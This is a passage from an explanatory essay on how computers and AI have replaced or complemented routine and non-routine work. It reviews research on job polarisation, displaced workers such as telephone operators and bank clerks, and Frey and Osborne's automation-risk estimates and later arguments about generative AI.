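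They measured offshorability with a rating by professional coders, chosen after they checked it against 415 news reports of European companies that had moved jobs abroad. When they included both factors in their 2011 analysis, routine work explained more of the polarisation than offshoring, which also played a part. One weakness is that they applied the American Dictionary's scores to European jobs, which assumes that a clerk in Lisbon does much the same work as one in Chicago. Michaels and his co-authors found that openness to trade was also associated with polarisation, but the association disappeared once they accounted for spending on research and development.

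### The dispute over wages

If computers raise the demand for some work and lower it for other work, wages should respond. In *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002), David Card and John DiNardo objected to the theory of skill-biased technical change because US wage inequality stabilised in the 1990s even though computers kept improving. They also pointed out that technology does not readily explain why the gap between men's and women's pay had narrowed. Anyone who uses computers to explain inequality has to account for the same timing, even if they reject the skill-biased theory.

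Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, criticized the task-based version. They argue that middle-wage occupations have been shrinking since at least the 1950s, whereas wage inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. They also found that changes in employment accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in pay changes across occupations in each period between 1979 and 2007. If changing demand were driving both, occupations that gained employment should generally have gained in pay too.

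That is a serious problem for the view that polarisation is the main cause of wage inequality, but less of a problem for the claim that computers replaced routine work. Middle-paid work and routine work are not the same, and by the measures in the 2003 paper, routine work was still growing in the 1960s. Pay in an occupation also depends on how many people enter it and who leaves. If a firm lays off its least experienced clerks, the average pay of those who remain rises even though demand for clerks has fallen.

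Other economists give polarisation a large role in inequality. Siu and Jaimovich (2019), in *Automation and the middle class*, call changes in occupational employment an important contributor to inequality in the United States, and FEPS's *Job polarisation has increased inequality across Western Europe* draws a similar conclusion for the countries it covers. The two sides disagree partly because they are trying to explain different things. When employment moves from middle-paid jobs to high-paid and low-paid ones, earnings become more unequal even if pay within every occupation stays the same. Mishel and his co-authors want to know why pay itself changed, which the task-based account explains much less well.

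### Why complementarity is harder to observe

The evidence that computers substitute for routine labour is fairly direct. Employment moved out of routine occupations, especially where computer use grew most, and German workers reported the same shift away from routine activities in their own jobs.

The evidence for complementarity is weaker, because the task scores are averages per worker. Suppose an industry employs 50 clerks and 50 managers. Computers replace 25 of the clerks, and nobody hires another manager. Managers now make up two thirds of the workforce instead of half, so the industry's average score for non-routine work has risen. The employment shares in the studies of polarisation have the same limitation, and so does the 60 percent estimate, which concerns the demand for graduates relative to other workers. Autor and colleagues accordingly describe computers as a "relative complement"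 to non-routine work. Showing that cheaper computers made employers want more of that work in total would require evidence on its absolute amount and its pay.

Data on pay offer some support. Highly educated men's earnings rose after 1979 even as more people went to college, which suggests that demand for these workers grew faster than supply. But the rise in earnings does not show how much of the growth in demand was due to computers.

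The productivity effect is also easy to miss, because it can reach workers whose own tasks have not changed. In an example from the economist Paul Krugman, a new technique halves the labour needed to make a hamburger patty. Hamburgers then sell better, so bakers hire more staff to make buns. A researcher who studied only patty-makers would overlook those jobs. Goos and colleagues use this example in their 2011 paper. They estimated the effect for Europe and found that shifts in product demand offset part of the polarisation caused by technology and offshoring.

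Computers may also complement workers in ways that employment records don't show. Better legal research may improve a lawyer's advice, for example, but the Dictionary has no score for the quality of advice. Economists still understand how technology complements work less well than how it replaces it, according to *How is new technology changing job design?*, published by IZA World of Labor. Some economists have since tried to measure the two effects separately by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of jobs.

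## Did the workers who lost routine work move into non-routine work?

In the 2003 model, people whose routine work loses value switch to non-routine tasks. Data on occupations cannot show whether this happened, because an occupation can shrink without anyone changing jobs. Suppose a company employs 100 typists, four retire each year, and it replaces none of them. After ten years it has 60 typists. If it has also hired 40 managers straight from university, its staff numbers are the same as if it had promoted 40 typists to manager. To tell the two cases apart, economists need data that follow the same people for many years.

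### Who left routine jobs

*Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes 2016) follows routine workers between 1976 and 2007, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has interviewed the same American families for decades. Abler workers were more likely to move into non-routine cognitive jobs, and less able ones to move into non-routine manual jobs. The wage premium for routine jobs fell significantly, and in the long run people who left had faster wage growth than people who stayed. *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (Cortes 2019) reports that, among men, this was true even of those who moved to lower-skilled manual jobs.

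These results fit the model's prediction about wages, but they do not show that the workers who stayed would have gained by leaving. Workers with a good offer are more likely to leave, and those who stop working have no later wage to compare.

Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, offers one reason why some people stay. He measured how much worse off each worker would expect to be in their best alternative occupation. Generalists, who had little to lose by switching, were more likely to leave routine work, and their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar workers who had started in non-routine jobs. Routine specialists, who had more to lose, mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly than those of generalists or of specialists in non-routine work.

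### Fewer people in routine work, more out of work

*Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2016) used the Current Population Survey to divide Americans aged 20 to 64 into 24 groups by age, sex and education. The share of them in routine jobs fell from 40.5 percent in 1979 to 31.2 percent in 2014. Roughly a third of the fall came from changes in the population's make-up, such as the shrinking number of people without a high-school diploma. Most of it occurred because people of a given age, sex and education became less likely to hold a routine job.

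Most of the decline occurred in nine of the 24 groups. Five groups of men with no more than a high-school diploma account for 94 percent of the fall in routine manual employment. Four groups of women under 50, with a high-school diploma or some college education, account for 62 percent of the decline in the likelihood of holding a routine cognitive job. The table gives the changes for four of the nine groups, in percentage points.

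| Group | Routine jobs | Non-routine manual jobs | Non-routine cognitive jobs | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 20–29, high-school diploma (1979–2014) | −21.1 | +7.8 | −3.8 | +17.2 |
| Men aged 30–49, high-school diploma (1979–2014) | −10.1 | +5.3 | −8.4 | +13.1 |
| Women aged 20–29, some college (1989–2014) | −13.5 | +9.9 | −4.4 | +8.0 |
| Women aged 30–49, high-school diploma (1989–2014) | −12.2 | +6.3 | −2.1 | +8.0 |

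None of the nine groups became more likely to do non-routine cognitive work, the kind that computers are supposed to complement. The men mostly ended up without a job, while the women were split more evenly between manual service work and no job.

The survey figures compare different people, since someone who was 25 in 1979 was 60 by 2014. The steep fall among people in their twenties therefore suggests that many newcomers never entered routine work, though it does not show exactly how much of the decline they account for. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) studied movements into and out of these jobs and also found that changes among the young mattered most.

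If the nine groups had kept their 1989 employment patterns, the share of the population without work would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points by 2014, instead of 3.1. But this calculation does not explain why those patterns changed. When Cortes and colleagues modelled the labour market, advances in automation alone explained a relatively small part of the combined changes. Other economists have pointed to import competition and the decline of manufacturing.

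### Swedish workers in declining occupations

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses administrative records covering Sweden's whole population to add up workers' earnings over most of a career. It follows people who were 25 to 36 years old in 1985 until 2013. It counts an occupation as declining if employment in its American counterpart fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016, as it did for typists, machine fitters and seamstresses. Declining occupations are not necessarily routine, but the earnings losses were broadly similar when the analysis included only occupations that technology had replaced.

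Compared with people of the same sex, age, education, earnings and county whose occupations had not declined, workers in declining occupations lost about 5 percent of their earnings over the 28 years, or roughly 1.4 years' pay, and about 2 percent of their time in employment. The losses were about 2 percent of earnings and 1 percent of employment when the comparison was limited to workers in similar occupations and industries.

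These losses are relative to other workers, who probably gained from new technology. If technology raised the other workers' earnings by 3 percent, for example, a 5 percent gap would mean that workers in declining occupations lost only about 2 percent in absolute terms. Many workers in declining occupations also moved to other occupations, which probably limited their losses.

Workers in the bottom third of their occupation's earnings in 1985 lost more than the average, at 8 to 11 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the 2003 model's assumption that workers move freely between jobs. If they could, the best typists should lose most, because few of them would be as good at something else. Edin and colleagues suggest that abler workers find new jobs more quickly, so they lose less by switching. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost employment, and retraining for just under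 a tenth.

The same researchers found similarly modest average losses in the United States, although those estimates were less precise. One might have expected larger losses outside Sweden, which has strong unions and spends heavily on helping people back into work.

### The telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operators made up about 2 percent of the American female workforce. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced most local operators in over half of the telephone network with dial telephones and mechanical switches. A city's exchange could change over in a few minutes, and neighbouring cities sometimes did so years apart. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to study both the women who lost their jobs and those who reached working age later. They focused on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed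 over by 1940.

Women usually changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to follow from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared operators in cities that automated their telephone exchanges with operators in cities that did not. They also compared both groups with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

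Ten years later, operators in the cities that had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, about a third below the usual rate. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all, or about 7 points if they had been over 25. Women who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. Few found other jobs in the telephone industry.

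The next generation did much better. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T hired most of its operators, the number of operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a changeover, but the share in work barely moved. The estimated change was +0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 percent of the group, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall in employment of that size with much confidence.

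Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. The typical pay of their occupations fell by about 1 percent. Under the 2003 classification, waiting tables is non-routine manual work and typing is routine. Much of the replacement work was therefore not the kind that computers would later complement.

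Mechanical switching complemented some labour. It created work for technicians, who were mostly men, and left long-distance and emergency calls to experienced operators. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that this did not explain why young women kept finding jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for available workers. In cities that depended on manufacturing, or where the Great Depression had weakened the economy, job losses appear to have outweighed this new demand for workers.

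### One bank, two departments

Whether people can move into better work also depends on how their employer divides up the remaining tasks. For *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) spent 15 months interviewing and observing staff at a large American bank, which they called Cabot Bank. In 1994 the bank began using cameras to make digital images of cheques and software to read the amounts. The deposit department downstairs used both, and the exceptions department upstairs used the images to deal with problems such as overdrafts.

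| | Deposits (downstairs) | Exceptions (upstairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | One operator prepared the cheques, typed in the amounts and balanced the deposit | Separate clerks handled overdrafts, stop-payment orders and signatures |
| Jobs after | Software read clear amounts; separate workers prepared cheques, typed in unclear amounts and balanced deposits | One clerk handled every kind of problem for a group of accounts |
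| Average hourly pay before, in 1998 dollars | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay in 1998 | $9.51 for preparing cheques, $11.00 for balancing, up to $13.50 for the best typists | $13.50 on average |
| Staff for the same volume of work | From 67 to 53 | From 650 to 470 |

Downstairs, the bank followed the equipment vendor's standard plan. Upstairs, the vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". His managers asked the clerks what irritated them, and the clerks proposed organising the work by customer account. Other banks bought the same technology and kept the narrow jobs, so the technology alone did not determine how jobs were designed.

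Reorganising the work upstairs also saved more labour than the technology did. Staff numbers fell from 650 to 530 before the cameras arrived and by another 60 afterwards, though managers may have reorganised only because they knew the cameras were coming. The rise in pay is somewhat overstated, because the earlier average excludes the fifth of the staff in more responsible positions.

The bank retrained most of the deposit operators to balance accounts on screen, and most of the clerks upstairs moved up a pay grade after 80 hours of training. It laid nobody off, because about 30 percent of the clerks upstairs left each year anyway. But the department eliminated 180 positions, almost all held by high-school graduates, and its managers began to recruit college graduates for the broader jobs.

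Evidence from one bank cannot show how common either outcome is. Autor and colleagues also leave open whether competition will eventually push banks towards one design.

### Better-paid tasks and better-off people

Non-routine work can become more valuable even if no former routine worker benefits. In the United States, the share of the population in non-routine cognitive jobs rose from 21.5 percent in 1979 to 28.2 percent in 2014. Some clerks became managers, but according to Cortes and colleagues, the ageing of the population and, above all, the growing number of college graduates account for the whole increase. If the mix of ages and education had stayed the same, the share would have fallen by 2.9 points.

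Whether people in routine jobs move into other work depends at least as much on how difficult the move is as on the wage offered elsewhere. According to IZA World of Labor, older workers and those who cannot borrow while they retrain find it hardest to acquire new skills and get jobs in other industries. Cabot Bank's clerks avoided much of that difficulty because their employer trained them for work in the same building.

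Studies that follow existing workers can also miss some of the people who lose out because they are never hired. Suppose the bank would have hired a high-school graduate into its exceptions department in 1990 but not in 1998. Researchers who tracked only the existing clerks would miss that loss and record higher pay and no layoffs.

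## How does Frey describe the division of work between people and machines?

Leaving routine work protects people only until machines can do their new work too. Frey has been writing about that limit since *The Future of Employment*, a paper he and Osborne circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. They say the 2003 model's predictions were accurate but argue that it would not hold for the twenty-first century, because computers no longer needed a programmer to write down every rule.

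Levy and Murnane's main example was driving. In 2004, they wrote that it was hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Engineers had collected data on roads and driving instead of trying to foresee every situation. Data also give engineers a way to measure success. Google, for example, could judge its translation software against United Nations documents that experts had already translated into six languages.

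### The same equation with a new boundary

Frey and Osborne keep the form of the 2003 equation and change what goes into it:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−b) × L_NS^b

L_S is susceptible labour, meaning work that computers could do whether or not it is routine, and L_NS is labour that is not susceptible. C is still computer capital. The 2003 model left truck drivers out of its equation because their work is manual and non-routine. In this equation they are part of L_S, in the same bracket as C.

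The form is unchanged, so the results for wages are too. Machines still complement workers in Frey and Osborne's version, but in a smaller set of tasks. They put paralegals at high risk and lawyers at low risk, and expected computerised legal research to complement lawyers' work in the medium term.

They define the safe labour as a sum of three kinds:

L_NS = L_PM + L_C + L_SI

The terms in the sum stand for perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Taken literally, the sum implies that an hour of negotiation is a perfect substitute for an hour of surgery, so it works better as a list of tasks safe from automation than as a description of production.

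### Three engineering bottlenecks

Each kind of safe labour corresponds to an engineering bottleneck, an ability that machines lacked in 2013 and that Frey and Osborne did not expect them to gain within a decade or two.

**Perception and manipulation.** Robots could recognise simple shapes but struggled to pick out objects in a cluttered room, handle irregularly shaped objects, and notice and recover when they dropped something. A private home was therefore harder for a robot than a supermarket or hospital, which architects design with large wheeled objects in mind.

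**Creative intelligence.** Computers could already produce novelty. A program called AARON had made thousands of line drawings, which galleries around the world exhibited. The hard part was specifying, clearly enough for a program, what makes a new idea valuable, especially since people disagree about this and change their minds.

**Social intelligence.** Negotiation, persuasion and care depend on recognising other people's emotions as they arise and responding sensibly. Computers struggled with this even in text-only conversations. At the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, the more sophisticated programs had failed to convince judges that they were human. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the programs' lack of common sense, another example of Polanyi's paradox.

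Engineers can sometimes get round a bottleneck by simplifying the surroundings, as in Autor's example of the Kiva warehouses, where robots read their exact position from bar-code stickers on the floor. Prefabrication similarly simplifies construction. A building site has an irregular layout and changes with the weather, but robots can do many of the same tasks in the controlled conditions of a factory. Adaptability therefore protects bricklayers only as long as builders keep laying bricks on site. Prefabrication was spreading in 2013, particularly in Japan.

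### Where the 47 percent comes from

To estimate how many jobs lay on each side of the boundary, Frey and Osborne used O*NET, the online successor to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Their data covered 702 occupations and about 97 percent of US employment.

They began with 70 occupations, choosing only ones they felt confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each job description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the job's tasks, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if the equipment could do all the tasks and 0 otherwise.

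They then trained a Gaussian process classifier on the 70 labelled occupations, using nine O*NET scores that reflect the bottlenecks, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier estimates the probability of a label from how closely an occupation's scores resemble those of the labelled occupations. It can pick up interactions, such as when one score matters only if another is high. It gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of computerisation.

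The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, it ranked the two correctly about 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that they had applied their judgement consistently. The test could not show whether that judgement was right, which they note would only become clear with time.

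Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. On that basis, 47 percent of US employment in 2010 was at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff and many production workers, as well as cashiers and telemarketers. Most jobs in management, education, healthcare, science and the arts were at low risk.

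The average scores in each group suggest which bottlenecks did the work.

| Average score | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |

Low-risk jobs require clearly more creative and social skill than the others, but less dexterity than high-risk jobs. Frey and Osborne attribute the position of the medium-risk group, which includes many repair workers, to perception and manipulation. Yet of the three scores for that bottleneck, only the one for cramped work space is higher in the medium-risk group than in the high-risk group. In practice, creativity and social intelligence are the main protection against automation in their estimate.

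Low-risk jobs also tended to pay better and employ more graduates. Frey and Osborne therefore expected computers to start replacing mainly low-paid workers instead of middle-paid ones, which would stop polarisation.

Oxford Martin School's *Long Read* (2019) calls the 47 percent a "startling prediction about the future of work", and many people have understood it as a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The figure measures technical susceptibility to automation over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". It includes everyone in an occupation with a probability of 0.72 but no one in an occupation with a probability of 0.68.

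They also left out much of what determines whether an employer buys a machine, including future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They did not consider jobs in which a computer takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others, or jobs that do not yet exist. They estimated how far the displacement effect could reach, but not the productivity effect. Even if every label was correct, which is disputed, the 47 percent figure cannot show whether demand for labour as a whole would fall.

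### Enabling and replacing technologies

Frey's book *The Technology Trap* (2019) is about how machines have affected workers since the Industrial Revolution. He divides technologies into enabling ones, which make people more productive in their existing tasks or create new jobs for them, and replacing ones, which take over their tasks. A review of the book in The National Interest, also titled *The Technology Trap*, lists the typewriter, which helped clerks, and computer-aided design, which helped architects, as enabling technologies. It lists assembly-line robots and the cash machine as replacing technologies. The cash machine is a doubtful example because the number of bank tellers rose while banks were installing the machines.

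In Frey's account, replacing technologies dominated the first Industrial Revolution. Frey and Osborne had earlier described how factories broke up the work of skilled artisans. In one workshop, two men made a plough in 11 operations, which took 118 hours of labour. A mechanised factory divided the work into 97 tasks among 52 people, most of them assisted by steam power, and needed 3.75 hours. The machines replaced the artisans' skill but created jobs for less skilled operatives.

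Tech Human's *The Technology Trap* quotes Frey as writing that "three generations of working people were made worse off", and reports that ordinary people waited more than half a century to benefit. Economic historians disagree about how badly workers fared. Frey and Osborne cite one estimate that real wages in Britain nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, another that working-class living standards rose by less than 15 percent between 1770 and 1870, and a third that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. Frey's account fits the more pessimistic estimates.

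Workers fared better in the early twentieth century. Electric machinery needed skilled operators, and larger firms needed more managers and clerks. Typewriters and calculators made office work cheaper and increased demand for educated workers to do it. Although these machines complemented clerks, clerks lost their wage premium over production workers because the supply of high school graduates grew faster than the demand for clerks, as Autor's condition about newcomers would imply.

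Splice Today's *The Technology Trap and the Future of Automation* reports that Frey considers computers, on the whole, a replacing technology. According to City Journal's *The Technology Trap*, he compares the effects of computers to those of the early factories. Frey and Autor agree on most of the facts here, but Frey puts more weight on the people who lost out.

He also gives politics a larger role than most economists do. According to a review published by LSE, the book's premise is that political power ultimately decides whether workers lose their jobs to machines. When William Lee sought a patent for his knitting machine, invented in 1589, Elizabeth I refused because she feared for the hand-knitters' livelihoods. In 1769, Parliament, by then dominated by property owners, made destroying machinery punishable by death. The government later sent 12,000 men against the Luddites, who rioted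 against new machines between 1811 and 1816.

The distinction's weak point is that a technology can move from one category to the other. Frey accepts that an enabling technology becomes a replacing one once demand for the product is saturated, as happened with cotton cloth. *Book review*, an essay about the book on the forum LessWrong, objects that saturation depends more on the wider economy than on the technology. A replacing technology also lowers costs, which helps other industries produce more, so it could count as enabling. The reviewer, like Gans, doubts that anyone can sort technologies in advance.

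That objection seems right if the distinction is used for prediction. The distinction is more useful for describing what happened to a particular group of workers over a particular period. Steam power replaced plough-makers but created jobs for machine operatives, so no single label describes its effect on both groups.

### Generative AI and the taxi driver

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne revisit their bottlenecks after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and conclude that machines have partly overcome each one.

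| Bottleneck | What AI could now do | What they still considered safe |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence | Remote, transactional exchanges, such as telemarketing | Work in person and long-standing relationships |
| Creative intelligence | New combinations of existing ideas | Conceptual leaps |
| Perception and manipulation | More tasks in structured settings, such as warehouses | Settings with many rare events and costly mistakes, such as city traffic |

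On creative work, they argued that AI does best when its developers know what to optimise, such as the score in a game. Nobody could have specified in advance what would make Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a porcelain urinal that he presented as art, a success. They thought AI could write another, probably dull, Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*.

Frey and Osborne expect in-person work to gain value, for the same reason that routine input raises the value of non-routine work in the 2003 model. For example, if AI writes everyone's love letters, the first date matters more. Similarly, Amazon gives large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and uses AI for smaller contracts that might not justify a person's time. These examples make the argument plausible, but Frey and Osborne offer no data showing that pay for in-person work has risen.

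Their more original argument is that technology can expose workers to more competition. Satellite navigation made it much less valuable to know the streets of New York by heart. When Uber arrived, people with little knowledge of a city could drive passengers around it. The number of jobs did not fall, but in a study with Thor Berger of Lund University, Frey found that drivers' hourly earnings dropped by about 10 percent when Uber entered a city. Uber also brought a new way of matching drivers with passengers, so satellite navigation cannot account for the whole drop.

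Frey and Osborne suggest that language models could do for writing what satellite navigation did for driving. Early experiments had found that the tools helped novices most, and this would let average writers, designers and programmers undercut more skilled ones.

For example, suppose 100 experienced advertising copywriters each produce 10 texts a week and sell them for £100 apiece. AI raises their output to 12 texts and allows 50 novices to enter the market and produce 10 each. The number of writers grows by half, and total output rises from 1,000 texts a week to 1,700. If the elasticity of demand is one, customers spend the same amount as before, so the price falls to about £59. An experienced writer is now 20 percent more productive but earns £706 a week instead of £1,000. A novice earns £588, which may well be more than in their previous job.

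Experienced writers would fare better if demand were more elastic. Frey and Osborne doubt that it is, because people have limited time to read or watch anything. They expect cheaper content to lead people to switch to better content more than to consume much more of it. But that reasoning applies better to entertainment than to software or legal documents, which people do not buy to fill their leisure time.

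### The lamplighters

A tool that makes a job easier may also be a step towards eliminating it. Lamplighters once carried torches and ladders through American towns to light gas lamps. The first electric street lights each had their own switch, which made the work so simple that children could do it on their way to school. Lamplighters therefore faced more competition, as taxi drivers later did. Then utilities began to control the lights from substations, and towns needed very few lamplighters.

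Frey and Osborne conclude from this that scoring a job by the share of its tasks a machine could do can be misleading. An economist who went through the lamplighter's tasks one by one would have concluded that the job was safe, because no engineer ever built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamp post. The job disappeared because those tasks were no longer needed.

In 2023, Frey and Osborne did not expect a "substation moment" for generative AI in the near future. People still had to write the prompt, choose among the results and usually edit them. Frey and Osborne believed that larger models alone would not end the need for this work, because developers were running short of new training data and the models still made things up. Like their 2013 forecast, this one depended on a judgement about the technology.

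### The cost of checking

In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), an essay for Social Europe, Frey describes the checking that AI leaves for people. A spreadsheet given the right figures adds them up correctly, but AI can produce a plausible document that is wrong. Where someone is accountable for the result, as in law or medicine, a person has to check the document. Frey calls this checking the verification tax. The net gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent checking.

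A lawyer who needs four hours to write a motion saves about an hour if AI drafts it in minutes and she verifies the draft in three hours. If verification takes five hours, she would have been quicker without the AI. If she skips verification, she risks filing errors. The New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy court with fabricated citations, which the opposing lawyers discovered.

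This argument seems to conflict with the one about taxi drivers. In 2023, Frey expected AI to make expertise less scarce, but in 2026 he describes expertise as the bottleneck. Both can be true if AI's effect depends on how serious errors are and how easily people can spot them. A novice with AI can compete with an expert at writing advertising slogans, because clients can easily judge whether a slogan is good enough. Few clients can tell whether a legal citation supports the argument, so they still need an expert, whose time becomes more valuable as AI produces more drafts. AI would then complement experts in work like this for as long as its output needs checking.

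Frey warns that if firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first drafts, they will eventually lack experienced people to check those drafts.

He also expects the verification tax to hold back economic growth. In Partridge's interview *Carl Benedikt Frey* (2026), he argues more broadly that new technology does not necessarily raise productivity. In the Social Europe essay, he cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that US labour productivity, adjusted for the business cycle, grew by only 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025. That is consistent with a high verification tax, but also with firms having barely begun to use the tools.

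### When the customer does the work

Frey's other argument of 2026 concerns work that leaves the labour market without a machine fully taking it over. *This Is Why You’re Drowning in Busywork* (2026) gives the example of laundresses. Washing clothes was a major urban occupation in the nineteenth century. The washing machine, along with running water and electricity, allowed households to do their own laundry, and laundresses lost their jobs to their former customers. Housewives did more washing than before because families began to expect clean clothes more often.

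He makes the same point about bank tellers in a column for the Financial Times. According to a summary by AI Directory, he argues that "Can a machine do this job?" is the wrong question and "Can the customer do without this job?" is a better one. Tellers survived the cash machine, but online and mobile banking later gave customers less reason to visit a branch. Another summary, *AI automation anxiety*, quotes him predicting a "self-service economy". It also notes his debt to the writer David Oks, who wrote the essay *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026).

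The task models don't account for customers who stop buying a service because they can do the work themselves. In both the 2003 and the 2013 equations, firms combine people and machines to make something that customers buy. In Bessen's formula, L = D(p)/A, self-service reduces D, the amount customers buy at a given price. A teller or translator may therefore lose work despite being more productive than ever and having excellent complementary skills. The translators in Frey's study with Llanos-Paredes may be an early example.

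Frey believes that AI is extending self-service to work that takes years of training. A homeowner can ask a chatbot why the boiler is losing pressure instead of calling an engineer. By January 2026, more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. He sees a benefit in this, but also "thinner expertise". In his view, a chatbot answers the question a person asks, whereas a good accountant points out the deduction the client had never heard of.

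It is much less clear how many paid jobs this will displace. Frey cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which nearly three quarters of the messages were unrelated to work, but many of the people who sent them would never have paid a professional. One family used a chatbot to find errors in a hospital bill and reduced it from $195,000 to under $33,000. Frey acknowledges that the family might not otherwise have had access to such help, in which case no billing specialist lost a client. Labour statistics cannot resolve this uncertainty, because they record the paid jobs that disappear but not the hours customers spend doing the work themselves.

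## How well did predictions of what machines cannot do hold up?

Economists have said several times since 2003 which tasks machines cannot do, and each time engineers have gone on to automate at least some of those tasks. The Oxford economist Daniel Susskind collected many of the early cases in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018).

| Year | Task thought safe | What followed |
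|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Driving through city traffic | A type of driverless car appeared in 2005, and companies were testing robotaxis from San Francisco to Shenzhen by 2023 |
| 2003 | Reading the handwriting on a cheque | By 2018, a phone app could read handwritten equations |
| 2003 | Medical diagnosis | In 2017, researchers reported software that recognised skin cancer in pictures as accurately as dermatologists |
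| 2013 | Taking orders and waiting at tables | Later that year, two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying |
| 2013 | Journalism, software engineering, science, architecture | By 2023, language models could write essays and code |
| 2015 | Identifying a bird from a glimpse | An app released that year identified birds from photographs |
| 2023 | Most tasks beyond the reach of GPT-4 | Developers released reasoning models in 2024, and progress sped up |

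Some of these cases are weaker than others. Susskind concedes that the car of 2005 had little autonomy. A tablet lets customers do part of the waiter's job by entering their own orders, but it can't carry the food. Autor and colleagues also limited their claims to the technology of 2003, and had already seen software read the clearer cheque amounts at Cabot Bank.

In 2023, Frey and Osborne wrote that the upper bound for language models "may not be too far from current models". This prediction held for only about a year. They had pointed to the shortage of new training data and to many engineers' expectation that computer chips would stop improving at the old rate by about 2025. They also noted that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million when nobody knew whether such models would make money.

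Developers found a way to keep improving models that depended less on new text. They built reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct attempts. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster at about the time these models appeared.

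Frey and Osborne had made an exception for major breakthroughs, so they were mainly wrong about how soon one would come. They discussed the form of reinforcement learning that relies on human raters, which is slow and expensive. In a footnote, they added that developers might be able to fix a model's false statements where a clear test of truth exists, such as whether a cited work is real, but they thought such tests were rare.

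### Machines need not reason like people

Tacit knowledge protected these tasks less than economists had expected. Autor's explanation is that machine learning infers the rules people follow but cannot state. On that view, diagnosing a disease was more routine than it looked. Susskind objects that many machines follow rules that no person has ever used.

His best example is the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Human experts considered the move awful, but AlphaGo went on to win. The original program had learned from 30 million moves by human experts. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from three days of games against itself, so it had no human games from which to infer players' tacit knowledge.

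Autor and colleagues wrote in 2003 that a computer need not reproduce everything a person does to perform a task. In 2014, Autor compared Google's car to a train on invisible tracks, because it relied on detailed maps that a human driver does not need. But Autor and colleagues still treated people's inability to state the rules they follow as the main obstacle to automation.

Tacit tasks may even be easier to automate than others. Susskind's *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (2017), an earlier version of the argument, cites AI researcher Andrew Ng's rule of thumb that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. People often find such quick judgements the hardest to explain.

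Susskind would replace "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if a machine could do it by following some set of rules, whether or not people follow those rules. His term describes the limits of automation more accurately, but it is less useful for forecasting. An economist can ask a worker today whether she can explain how she does her job, but often nobody knows that a task is routinisable until a machine does it.

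Defenders of the 2003 argument can reply that it never required any task to be impossible for machines. Susskind distinguishes a strong reading, in which machines cannot do non-routine tasks at all, from a weak one, in which they are only better at routine tasks. He attacks the strong reading because most of the models use it. The weak reading is closer to the 2003 paper's first postulate, that computers replace people more easily in routine work. If the weak reading holds, people can specialise in whatever machines do relatively badly, even if machines can do everything.

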